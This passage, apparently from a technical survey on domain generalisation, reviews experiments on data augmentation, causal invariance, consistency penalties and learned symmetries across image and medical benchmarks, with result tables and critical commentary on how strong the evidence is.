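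The table gives a normalised error, E/(E + E₀), averaged over 12 datasets, where E is the method's error and E₀ is the error from assuming that the image has no effect. A perfect method scores 0, and the no-effect assumption scores 0.5. For IV-like regression, the table shows the version that chose α by estimating the size of the true weights.

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All of these |
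|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Plain augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| IV-like regression | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Pure instrumental regression | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.646 | not computed |
| IRM | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| RICE | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.974 | 0.959 |

Plain augmentation clearly improved on ERM. IV-like regression improved on plain augmentation mainly with Gaussian noise, and even there the difference was smaller than the standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.09. None of the average scores is meaningfully below 0.5, so on average these methods recovered the effect no better than assuming there is no effect, though their scores varied widely between datasets. Invariant causal prediction may have scored relatively well because it is conservative, since a method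 that returns no causes would score 0.5.

RICE did worse than ERM, which is surprising because its penalty is close to the other methods in the linear model. The implementation may explain this. Akbar and colleagues gave RICE only a fraction of the original examples, to compensate for the extra copies it makes. They also trained it by gradient descent, whereas ERM, plain augmentation and IV-like regression used exact formulas. IRM, also trained by gradient descent, scored about the same as RICE. The result is therefore weak evidence against the penalty itself.

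The theorem doesn't strictly cover these scores either, because Akbar and colleagues compared the weights without accounting for the covariance of the inputs, both here and in the simulation. Valid augmentation can increase this unweighted error. For example, with two noisy copies of C, adding unlimited noise to one of them raises the error from 2/9 to 1/4.

Finally, they tested the red and green digits from the original IRM experiments, where colour is misleading in the test domain. Their augmentations were small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Plain augmentation did substantially better than ERM, and IV-like regression with α chosen by cross-validation did best overall. They concede that choosing α on data from the training distribution is questionable when the goal is to do well on a different one. In the small case above, every increase in the noise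 raises the training-domain error, so choosing the noise level on validation data from that domain would lead to no augmentation.

### Changing the cause and keeping the background

A causal invariant transformation breaks a spurious correlation by changing everything except the cause. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, propose changing the cause and keeping the rest. For a coloured digit, their method keeps the colours, draws a different digit and changes the label to match. In the photo studio, this would mean replacing a horse on grass with a camel on the same grass and labelling it "camel".

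In their model, hidden variables link the causal feature to other features of the image. They measure the link between two features as twice their mutual information, which is zero exactly when the features are independent. They prove that randomising the causal feature, the features linked to it, or both removes the link. They classify the method of Wang and colleagues as randomising the linked features. Changing only the causal feature avoids the need to list all the other features.

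Removing the link is enough if the causal feature alone determines the label, as Reddy and colleagues assume. It isn't enough in the second photo studio, where the animal and the background are already independent but the labelling errors depend on the background.

Reddy and colleagues tested several image generators on three sets of altered digits and on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour. In the digit training sets, colour or texture matched the digit about 95% of the time, and digits 0 to 4 always had thin strokes while 5 to 9 had thick ones. The test digits had none of these correlations. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

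| Training method | Coloured digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| ERM, with the unlinked examples repeated | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| CutMix (patches pasted between images) | 43.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 91.1 |
| Other features changed, CycleGAN | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 |
| Causal feature changed, conditional GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
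| Causal feature changed, diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

The diffusion model gave the best results on all four datasets, while the conditional GAN, an older kind of generator, made the same type of change and did worse than ERM on all of them. The quality of the generated images evidently mattered at least as much as which feature they changed, so the table doesn't show whether it is better to change the causal feature or everything else. CutMix did poorly on the digits, probably because a patch cut from a coloured digit still links the digit's shape to its colour.

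The generators also required knowing which training examples lacked the spurious link, because Reddy and colleagues trained them on those examples. ERM with those examples repeated uses the same knowledge, so it is the fairer baseline. The diffusion model beat it by 5 points on the coloured digits, about 16 and 17 on the other two digit sets, and 2 on hair colour.

### How many examples a known symmetry saves

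An invariance should also reduce the amount of data a model needs. If n rotations leave the label unchanged, each labelled point determines the label at n points. Theory for some simpler kinds of model predicts that they then need only about 1/n as many examples. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this prediction on a task with an exactly known symmetry.

The inputs are points in a flat ring. Around the ring, n regions with positive labels alternate with n regions with negative labels, so turning the ring by 360/n degrees leaves the pattern unchanged. Adly used the same small network throughout, with 5% of the labels wrong, and recorded the smallest training set size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

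One version of the model averages the network's outputs over all n rotations of the input. It is exactly invariant to rotating the input by one petal, since this only reorders the terms in the average. A control also averages over n rotations, but in steps of 0.7 times the correct angle.

| Number of petals, n | Correct rotations | No averaging | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
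| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | more than 6,400 |

With 12 petals, the correct rotations reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 16, roughly as the theory predicts, but the exact rate is very uncertain. In a replication with new random seeds and a somewhat different training procedure, the factor was only 2. Adly measures how fast the reduction grows with n, on a scale where the theory predicts 1. The main experiment gave 1.28 and the replication gave 0.47, with an interval for the replication from −0.63 to 1.72 after allowing for variation between training runs. A third run with a finer range of training-set sizes was inconclusive. Adly calls the study exploratory, partly because this measure was chosen after a first look at the data.

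Averaging over the wrong rotations clearly did harm. From 3 to 8 petals, the control needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the network without averaging. Its rotated copies often land on parts of the ring with the opposite label, so their outputs tend to cancel. Adly is cautious about this comparison because the interval for the difference in growth rates includes zero, but the number of examples needed measures harm more directly than its growth rate does. The control is closer to a set of invalid transformations than to a wrong symmetry, since n of its steps cover only 70% of the circle and the resulting model isn't exactly invariant to anything.

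Adly also broke the symmetry in part of the training data by replacing up to 30% of the labels with labels from a rule that lacks it. The saving still grew with n at nearly the same rate, between 1.12 and 1.28. The true rule and the test labels kept the symmetry, so the experiment shows tolerance of bad labels but doesn't show what happens when a transformation is valid for some inputs and invalid for others.

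### Averaging at test time

Another version of Adly's model averaged over the correct rotations in training but not at test time. In the main experiment, it never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. When Adly added the averaging at test time, its accuracy exactly matched the invariant model's after every pass through the training data.

The results match exactly because the two are then the same model. The model failed without averaging because the training loss applied to the average of the n outputs, which put no direct constraint on any single output. Plain augmentation applies the loss to each copy separately, so Adly's result doesn't show that plain augmentation fails on this task.

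Unlike a consistency penalty, averaging at test time makes h(T(x)) = h(x) hold exactly for every input, including inputs unlike any in training. The set of transformations must be finite, and applying any of them to all the transformed copies of the input must only reorder the copies. With n transformations, each prediction takes n times as much computation.

Averaging a model's predictions over the two backgrounds can correct it without retraining. In the photo studio, the ERM model gives a probability of 99% that the label equals the shape on one background and 17% on the other. These average to 58%, so the averaged model follows the shape. If the model had learned to use only the background, the average would be 50% for every photograph, and recovering the shape would require retraining.

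## Benchmark experiments on natural and medical images

In experiments on real images, researchers train a model on some domains and measure its accuracy on another. The usual procedure is leave-one-domain-out testing. With four domains, they train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each domain has been the test domain once.

### Three datasets and a strong baseline

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. VLCS contains 10,729 photographs of five classes from four image collections, which differ mainly in background and viewpoint. iWildCam consists of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, with training pictures from 200 locations and test pictures from other locations. The usual score for iWildCam, macro F1, balances missed animals against false identifications for each species and then averages over species, so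 rare species count as much as common ones.

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the weight of a penalty. Choosing them by accuracy in the test domain means that domain is no longer unseen, and choosing them by accuracy in the training domains can favour models that use spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. Earlier papers also used different datasets and networks, which made their claims hard to compare.

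Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under three model-selection rules. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on every dataset. Wang and colleagues quote results from this work in which ERM averages 85.5% on PACS, while five specialised methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), score between 83.5% and 84.6%. On VLCS, ERM averages 77.5% and the others 76.7% to 78.6%. After Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, beating a poorly tuned ERM was no longer good evidence for a new method.

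Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks on six datasets for recognising actions, machine faults and sentiment. They gave every method the same data splits, the same number of trials for tuning its settings and the same selection rule, which used only the training domains. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is best everywhere.

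The results in their tables favour the specialised methods somewhat more than this conclusion suggests. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised tasks to training, had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by about 1 to 8 percentage points. But there is still much room for improvement. On machine faults, ERM reached 69.9% and MOOSA 78.2%, while a network trained on the test domain itself reached 99.9%.

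On PACS and VLCS, the best published results have also moved further ahead of ERM. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.7% on PACS for its own method, 90.0% for the best earlier one and 85.5% for ERM. On VLCS the figures are 80.8%, 80.0% and 77.3%. The ERM figure for PACS is the same as the one from 2020, so some of the gap may come from better tuning of the newer methods.

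### A consistency penalty with learned translators

Wang and colleagues tested RICE, their consistency-penalty method, on both datasets in 2022. It's hard to write a program that redraws a photograph as a cartoon, so they used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images between two collections without matched pairs. They trained translators between every pair of training domains. RICE then penalised differences between the classifier's outputs on an image and on its translations.

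The table gives accuracy on PACS in per cent. The middle column shows ERM with the translated images as extra training examples.

| Test domain | ERM | ERM with translated images | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.2 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Art | 84.7 | 84.9 | 87.8 |
| Cartoons | 80.8 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| Sketches | 79.3 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| Average | 85.5 | 85.7 | 88.4 |

The translated images alone added only 0.2 points, and the penalty added another 2.7. The small gain from the translated images makes sense because ERM already trains on every training style in the original images. As with the coloured digits, only the penalty uses the pairing between each image and its copies. On VLCS, RICE averaged 79.3% against 77.5% for ERM, with most of the gain in one of the four collections.

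The comparison with plain ERM is fairly weak evidence because Wang and colleagues copied the baseline results instead of rerunning them. They used a penalty weight of 0.5 on both datasets without explaining how they chose it, and they give no measure of variation between training runs. The comparison with the middle column is stronger evidence because they trained both models themselves, but they still report only one figure per test domain.

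Theorem 3 requires data from only one domain, but the translators had to learn from several. When sketches were the test domain, no translator produced sketches, so invariance among photographs, art and cartoons had to carry over to a new style. The theorem doesn't cover this transfer, though the result suggests it happened to some extent.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on one domain at a time, without the translator into the test domain. RICE again did much better than ERM. Tested on one VLCS collection, a model trained on a single other collection beat the model trained on three. But the translators had learned from images of other domains, so this was not strictly single-domain training.

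### Changing only what misleads

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) proposes randomising the features that vary between domains and mislead the model, while keeping those that vary but remain useful. Generic augmentations, such as random rotations and colour changes, aren't designed for any particular difference between domains.

For iWildCam, the augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it into an empty picture from another camera, but only from a place where the same species sometimes appears. This changes the trees and rocks but keeps the habitat plausible. For microscope images of tissue, the augmentation varies the colour of the stain, which often differs between hospitals.

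Targeted augmentation preserves the habitat, which departs from strict causal invariance. If the animal's appearance is the causal feature, moving a giraffe into a rainforest is a causal invariant transformation, and the worst case in Theorem 1 includes domains where giraffes live in rainforests. Real cameras are unlikely to record such a domain. The habitat can also help identify a half-hidden animal in a dark picture, even at a new location. Targeted augmentation gives up some protection against unrealistic domains in exchange for better accuracy in realistic ones.

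### Matching the pairs

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* compares generic and targeted augmentation, with and without a consistency penalty, on five datasets: PACS, iWildCam, ImageNet-9, NICO and Camelyon. The backgrounds change in ImageNet-9 and NICO, and the task in Camelyon is to detect tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. The scores are macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for the rest. "Matched" means training used logit attribution matching, the penalty that compares only the evidence for the labelled class.

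| Training method | ImageNet-9 | NICO | PACS | iWildCam | Camelyon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.3 | 95.3 | 82.8 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Generic augmentation | 85.3 | 96.0 | 83.3 | 33.8 | 84.3 | 76.6 |
| Generic, matched | 85.6 | 96.1 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Targeted augmentation | 86.0 | 95.9 | 84.5 | 36.5 | 90.5 | 78.7 |
| Targeted, matched | 88.1 | 96.5 | 86.0 | 41.2 | 93.5 | 81.1 |

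On iWildCam, targeted augmentation added 6.3 points to ERM's score and matching added another 4.7. Across the datasets, targeted augmentation added 7.3 points on average and matching 2.4. Augmentation mattered much more here than in the RICE experiment, probably because many of the augmented images showed combinations that the training data lacked.

This comparison is also fairer than the one for RICE, because the researchers trained every model three times and chose the penalty weight without using the test domain. They chose it using a separate validation domain for iWildCam and Camelyon, and using held-out data from the training domain for the other datasets.

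IRM and three other older methods that compare domains also received the targeted images, as an additional training domain. Their averages ranged from 75.2 to 77.6, below the 78.7 for plain augmentation. So even with better data, these methods didn't beat ERM on average.

Matching also needed fewer augmented copies than plain augmentation. On ImageNet-9, the researchers made copies of between 5% and 100% of the training images. Matching reached 88.1% with copies of only 5%, slightly more than the 87.8% that plain augmentation reached with copies of every image. Both methods did worse with a less accurate tool for cutting out the objects. Matching then reached 86.6% and plain augmentation 83.9%.

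### Why it helps to match only the labelled class

A penalty on all classes can train the model to ignore any animal that the pasting removed, as with the giraffe and the zebra. To test whether this matters, the researchers added a small cut-out of another animal to the background of every iWildCam picture. The table gives macro F1 with targeted augmentation.

| Penalty | Original iWildCam | With a second animal |
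|---|---|---|
| None (plain augmentation) | 36.5 | 28.2 |
| Probabilities of all classes (KL divergence) | 40.3 | 26.3 |
| Scores of all classes | 34.3 | 23.9 |
| All activations in the last hidden layer | 36.0 | 25.3 |
| Score of the labelled class | 38.5 | 28.8 |
| Contributions to the labelled class's score | 41.2 | 29.8 |

When the picture contained a second animal, every penalty on all classes did worse than no penalty, while both penalties on the labelled class's score did better than no penalty. Matching each activation's contribution also worked better than matching only the total contribution, because differences between contributions can cancel in the total.

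Camelyon has only two classes, so this problem shouldn't arise. A penalty on all the probabilities scored 94.8% there and logit attribution matching scored 93.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can produce new backgrounds without a supply of photographs of empty scenes. Yadav and colleagues trained an encoder to match versions of the same object on generated backgrounds. They discarded any image in which a detector could no longer find the object. They then trained the encoder with labels using GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups (combinations of class and background) with the highest loss.

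They tested the method on three datasets:

- Waterbirds is the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water.
- MetaShift has cats indoors and dogs outdoors in training, and both on shelves in the test.
- Their version of NICO++ has foxes and wolves in four settings in training, and in autumn or dim scenes in the test.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. DFR retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, and DaC recombines parts of existing images.

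| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| DaC | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| Generated backgrounds, matched | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The new method improves greatly on ERM, but its lead over the best rival is only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++. The smallest test group in NICO++ has 113 images, so sampling error alone is about 3 points for that group. The lead is clear only on MetaShift. The new method also used group labels in training, whereas DFR and DaC needed them only for validation.

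Without the matching stage, the method scored 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% listed for GroupDRO alone. Extra backgrounds therefore didn't help there without matching, although other training details also differed. Such details can have large effects, since using one learning rate for all layers lowered the full method's score from 92.5% to 85.8%, a bigger drop than from removing the matching stage.

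For NICO++, Yadav and colleagues excluded autumn and dim scenes from the generator's instructions. This prevents the most direct leakage, but both the generator and the pretrained classifier could have learned from such scenes earlier.

### Generating new examples from a single domain

Xu and colleagues start with labelled images from one domain and use a text-to-image generator to make more. They learn a code for each class from the training images, and then a series of style codes. Each new style must differ from the earlier ones while keeping the class recognisable. They train the classifier on both the original and generated images.

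The PACS experiments used each domain in turn for training and the other three for testing. The new method's average accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 49.3% for ERM and 71.1% for the best earlier method. On VLCS, the corresponding figures were 73.4%, 59.6% and 63.8%. The lead over the earlier method on PACS comes mostly from training on sketches, where the new method reached 80.3% and the earlier one 62.9%. The new method was about 9 points worse than the earlier one when trained on art, and about 4 points worse when trained on cartoons.

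A simpler version shows that much of the gain comes from the generator supplying labelled examples of a test domain. With sketches as the training domain, adding images generated from the words "a photo of a" and the class name raised accuracy from 27.5% to 66.9%. Photographs are one of the three test domains here, so the classifier was trained on a domain it was supposed never to have seen.

Each generated image shows a new object rather than a transformed copy of a training image, and its label comes from the instructions to the generator. The method can therefore add shapes that were absent from the training data, which no causal invariant transformation can do. But it has no pairs of original and transformed images on which to enforce invariance, and it depends on what the generator has already learned about each class.

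### Whether the test domain is really new

Pretraining also makes it hard to tell whether a test style is new to a classifier, because the pretraining data may include styles that are absent from the labelled training data. Most of the networks in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or on the image–caption pairs used for CLIP. ERM's accuracy of 97.2% on PACS photographs and 79.3% on sketches may partly reflect the number of photographs in the pretraining data.

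Better pretraining can also reduce the benefit of augmentation. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation and matching together raised the score of an ImageNet-pretrained network by 11 points, from 30.2 to 41.2. A much larger CLIP network, fine-tuned with a different method, scored 46.0 without augmentation or matching, and adding both raised its score by only 2.7 points.

Comparing training methods on the same pretrained network is still fair, but it doesn't show how well any of them would handle a style that was new to the network. The Camelyon experiment provides some evidence on this because its network started from random weights. Targeted augmentation and matching raised accuracy from 65.2% to 93.5% there, so large gains don't require pretraining.

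A high score also doesn't show which features a model uses, because a spurious cue can keep its relation to the label even in a new domain. On ImageNet-9, heat maps suggest that the matched model relies more on foreground objects than the one trained with plain augmentation, but the researchers show only a few examples. On iWildCam, the augmentation deliberately preserves the habitat, so a higher score could come partly from a non-causal feature.

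### Medical images from a different scanner

In medical segmentation, a model marks which parts of a scan belong to an organ or a tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. As a percentage, a perfect score is 100. CT and MRI can show the same anatomy with very different patterns of brightness, so training a model on one and testing it on the other is a hard test of generalisation.

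Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Single-Source Cross-modality Medical Image Segmentation via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, trained a segmentation model on one type of scan and tested it on others. They used an image generator to redraw each scan in a new style while following the outlines of the labelled anatomy. They trained the model with a contrastive penalty to represent matching patches of the original and redrawn scans similarly.

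The table gives Dice scores for vertebrae in the lower spine, with CT scans for training and MRI scans for testing.

| Training method | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 0.05 |
| Basic augmentation, with the penalty | 0.4 |
| Generated styles, without the penalty | 67.5 |
| Random changes in intensity, with the penalty | 73.2 |
| Generated styles, with the penalty | 74.9 |
| Training on MRI scans | 87.4 |

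The penalty added 7.4 points when used with the generated styles but almost nothing with basic augmentation, where it encouraged invariance to changes in colour and shape that were too limited to resemble the difference between CT and MRI. Random intensity changes did nearly as well as the generated styles, so the generator wasn't essential.

The advantage over other methods varied by task. For abdominal organs, again from CT to MRI, the method scored 86.2, compared with 85.7 for the best earlier method. For lungs, from CT to X-ray, the scores were 78.8 and 68.0.

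Chen and colleagues included "MRI" among the styles they requested from the generator, which had already learned from medical images. The method therefore used knowledge of the test domain, though no labelled scans from it. They also found that the generator sometimes changed small structures, such as the arch at the back of a vertebra. The original labels are then wrong for those parts of the redrawn scan, so the transformation is not strictly valid.

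### Whether invariant features are enough

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, argue that a model shouldn't rely on invariant features alone. They distinguish stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, from the raw image, whose relation to the label varies between domains. If the image contains information about the label that the stable features lack, the best predictor for a given domain uses both.

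This argument compares the best predictor for each domain, and these predictors can differ. In the photo studio domain where background and label agree only 10% of the time, the most accurate rule is to predict the opposite of what the background suggests. But a model trained in the original studio would learn to follow the background. So the argument shows that useful information may be lost, but not that one fixed predictor can use it safely in every domain. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns the worst case.

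The MaskGen method gives the segmentation model both the image and features from a second, frozen network. During training, it randomly blanks out some of these inputs so the model can't depend entirely on the image. The frozen network learned only from synthetic scans, so its features could not have exposed the model to the test images beforehand.

The table gives validation Dice scores. The last column uses the best of three blanking rates for each dataset, which slightly favours it.

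| Change between training and test | Stable features only | Image and features | Image and features, with blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT to MRI, abdomen | 64.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| New type of MRI, brain tumours | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| CT to MRI, blood vessels in the brain | 51.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Milder to severe heart disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| New imaging phase, abdomen | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
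| New site, prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Combining the image with the stable features improved on the stable features alone by 0.5 to 5.9 points, but only reliably with blanking. Without blanking, the combination did worse than the stable features alone on three of the six datasets.

On the test scans, MaskGen averaged 59.7 across the six datasets, compared with 48.8 for ERM. The best baseline, which randomly alters image intensities, averaged 58.0. Diaz and colleagues tuned the main setting of each baseline and used the same strong augmentations for nearly all the methods. MaskGen's advantage was larger with only five labelled patients. For abdominal organs, it scored 53.4, compared with 37.8 for the best baseline and 5.4 for ERM.

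These results show that this particular set of stable features was incomplete, not necessarily that invariance is insufficient. The frozen network may discard fine anatomical detail that a segmentation model needs in every domain. The raw image might help less if the representation kept all the causal information.

The heart scans differ from the other datasets because severe disease changes the anatomy itself, not just its appearance in the scan. On the test scans, ERM scored 63.6, MaskGen 65.8 and the best method 66.2, with standard errors of about 3 points. The small differences are consistent with the theory, since learning to ignore changes in appearance doesn't help a model label anatomy unlike any in its training data.

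## Measurements of whether real datasets fit the assumptions

A benchmark score depends on the training method, the network and the data, so it is weak evidence about whether an assumed invariance holds. Some researchers have examined the datasets more directly.

### Whether a dataset favours some orientations

A photograph of a coffee mug still shows a mug when turned upside down, but photographs of upside-down mugs are rare. For this transformation T, g(T(x)) = g(x) holds but p(T(x)) = p(x) does not, where p is the probability density of the inputs. The theorems of Wang and colleagues require only the first equation. Most theory about the benefits of augmentation assumes the second, which affects whether augmentation improves accuracy on data like the training data.

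Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measure how badly the second equation fails. They randomly transform half of a dataset, leave the other half alone, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. The network's accuracy on held-out examples can't exceed 50% if every orientation is equally common, but it can approach 100% if every object has one recognisable standard orientation. For quarter turns the maximum is 87.5%, because a quarter of the transformed images are turned by zero degrees and look like originals. The test uses no labels, so it can't show whether the transformation preserves them.

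All the benchmarks tested strongly favour some orientations. The table shows four of them, with the effect of randomly rotating the training data. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories. QM7b and QM9 contain small molecules, and the task is to predict their dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is distributed. Scores are per cent accuracy for the digits and shapes, and errors for the molecules, where lower is better.

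| Dataset | Rotation detected | Original test data, no augmentation | Original test data, augmentation | Rotated test data, no augmentation | Rotated test data, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (accuracy) | 86.9% | 98.8 | 97.6 | 40.7 | 97.6 |
| ModelNet40 (accuracy) | 93.9% | 78.1 | 62.0 | 16.9 | 62.4 |
| QM7b (error) | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 161 | 53 |
| QM9 (error) | 98.3% | 275 | 245 | 471 | 243 |

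On the original test data, augmentation lowered accuracy by 16 points on ModelNet40 and by 1.2 points on MNIST, but it reduced errors on both sets of molecules. On rotated test data, it helped on every dataset, raising accuracy on ModelNet40 by 45 points. The rotated results matter more for domain generalisation if objects in the new domain can face any direction.

The loss probably occurs because orientation helps to identify the shapes, which are already aligned in the usual version of ModelNet40. Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the category from orientation alone, which they estimated with an untrained network. Accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For the original molecular tasks they tested, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. When they aligned each QM7b molecule with its own dipole moment, the ratio rose to about 3.5, and a model with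 built-in rotational symmetry did worse than an ordinary one.

In the terms used for the photo studio, orientation in ModelNet40 is a spurious feature that happens to be reliable in the test data too, so ignoring it should reduce accuracy somewhat. But augmentation reduced accuracy by 16 points, far more than the 3.6 points that orientation adds, so the ratio is better as a warning sign than as an estimate of the harm. Lawrence and colleagues don't yet have a threshold above which augmentation should be avoided.

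It is less clear why augmentation helps so much on molecules that are almost perfectly aligned. One hypothesis is that small parts of a molecule occur in many orientations even when whole molecules don't. When the researchers cut QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods of bonded atoms, the network detected rotation only 65.9% of the time, down from 98.3%. But the figure was also low, at 55.6%, for neighbourhoods of ten points in ModelNet40, where augmentation was harmful, so the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation.

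### Valid augmentation can still raise the error

Lawrence and colleagues also studied linear regression in which the true function is exactly invariant. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of features, d₀ the number of dimensions that the transformations leave alone, and σ² the noise variance. If d is less than n − 1 and there is no regularisation, the expected errors on the original distribution, beyond the noise itself, are

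without augmentation: σ²d / (n − d − 1)

with all transformed copies: σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1).

With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant dimensions, augmentation cuts this error from about 1.02σ² to 0.11σ². It helps here even if some orientations are more common than others in the inputs.

The result can reverse when there are more features than examples. A feature that changes under the transformation may correlate strongly with one that doesn't, which gives the learner a second source of information about the same effect. Augmentation prevents the learner from using that second source. This worsens performance on the original distribution, but the correlation might not hold in a new domain.

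Averaging predictions over the transformations at test time carries a different risk, even with few features. Ordinary regression can give two nearly identical features coefficients with large errors of opposite sign, which cancel in the prediction. If only one of the features is invariant, averaging removes the other's contribution, so the errors no longer cancel and the prediction error can be arbitrarily large.

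### Classes that lose accuracy

Good average accuracy can hide harm to particular classes. Earlier work reviewed by Bouyahia and colleagues found that augmentation can raise accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others. Balestriero and colleagues reported this in 2022, and in 2023 Kirichenko and colleagues presented a framework for how augmentation affects the learning of individual classes.

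Accuracy on one class can fall even if the transformation changed no labels. Suppose 100 test photographs each show a computer on a desk, and annotators labelled half of them "computer" and half "desk", more or less at random. Without augmentation a model answers "computer" 80% of the time, and with augmentation 30% of the time. Its accuracy on the "computer" class falls from 80% to 30%, although every answer is correct for something in the picture and the average accuracy stays at 50%. If either answer were accepted as correct, there would be no fall.

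Now suppose that tight cropping often cuts the computer out of the picture while the label "computer" stays. The model learns to call bare desks computers, which would still be wrong under better test labels. Here g(T(x)) = g(x) does fail for some images, and the remedy is to crop less, at least for the affected classes. Scoring the same model against single labels and then against all acceptable labels would help separate the two causes.

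A valid transformation can also remove more information about some classes than about others. Lawrence and colleagues found that some ModelNet40 classes are more consistently aligned than others, so random rotation destroys more information about those classes.

### Learning the transformations from data

If people don't know which transformations are harmless, they might try to learn them. Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, train a predictor and its augmentations together. The method learns one or more matrices called generators, each of which describes a tiny change such as a rotation through a very small angle. Applying that change over and over produces larger ones, in the same way that one-degree rotations add up. Each training step draws random amounts of change and minimises

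α · (loss on the originals) + β · (loss on the transformed copies, with labels to match) + λ · (similarity between originals and copies) + penalties for complicated or duplicate generators.

When the label should be invariant, the matching label is the original one. Without the similarity term, the method could satisfy the first two terms by leaving every input unchanged.

Two experiments tested this on rotated handwritten digits. In one, the training and test images covered all angles. In the other, the training images were rotated by at most 90 degrees in either direction and the test images by more. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

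| Augmentation | Same angles in training and test | New angles in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Learned by LieGAN | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| Learned by LieAugmenter | 99.1 | 90.8 |
| Rotations, specified in advance | 99.1 | 99.1 |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues write that their method matches the specified rotations on new angles, but its average is 8 points lower, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. They suggest that confusion between 6 and 9 explains part of the gap. It can't explain most of the gap, because the specified rotations create the same ambiguity and still reached 99.1%. That result also means that real 6s and 9s can usually be told apart at any angle.

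LieGAN, an earlier method, looks for transformations that leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. Lawrence and colleagues found that their benchmarks lacked this invariance. When the training angles were restricted, LieGAN's estimate of the rotation became less accurate and more variable, although augmentation with the transformations it learned still worked about as well as LieAugmenter.

LieAugmenter users have to choose how many generators to learn. Rotation in the plane needs one. With two, the method learned the same rotation twice, and with four or six the generators became noisier but still combined into valid rotations. On synthetic data with no continuous symmetry, it learned a different, very simple generator in each run. This disagreement between runs is a useful warning that the symmetry may be absent, but someone who trained the model only once would miss it. Prediction error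 was no worse than without augmentation.

The standard version of LieAugmenter did worse on a partial symmetry. In another synthetic dataset, rotating the input by 60 degrees left the label unchanged, but rotating it by 30 degrees did not. The method correctly learned to use rotation but wrongly applied it through every angle. Its squared error was 0.0212, about five times the 0.0041 of a network without augmentation. A version that used only whole-number multiples of the learned rotation had an error of 0.0034.

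### Why a good fit doesn't certify a transformation

Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that, without the similarity term and the other penalties, the best solution uses only valid transformations. The proof assumes unlimited data, labels without noise and a unique best predictor. It also assumes that transformed inputs stay within the range where the data determine the right answer.

The photo studio data violate the assumption about noise because the labels correlate more strongly with the background than with the animal's shape. An objective that rewards a good fit would therefore favour replacing the animal over swapping the background.

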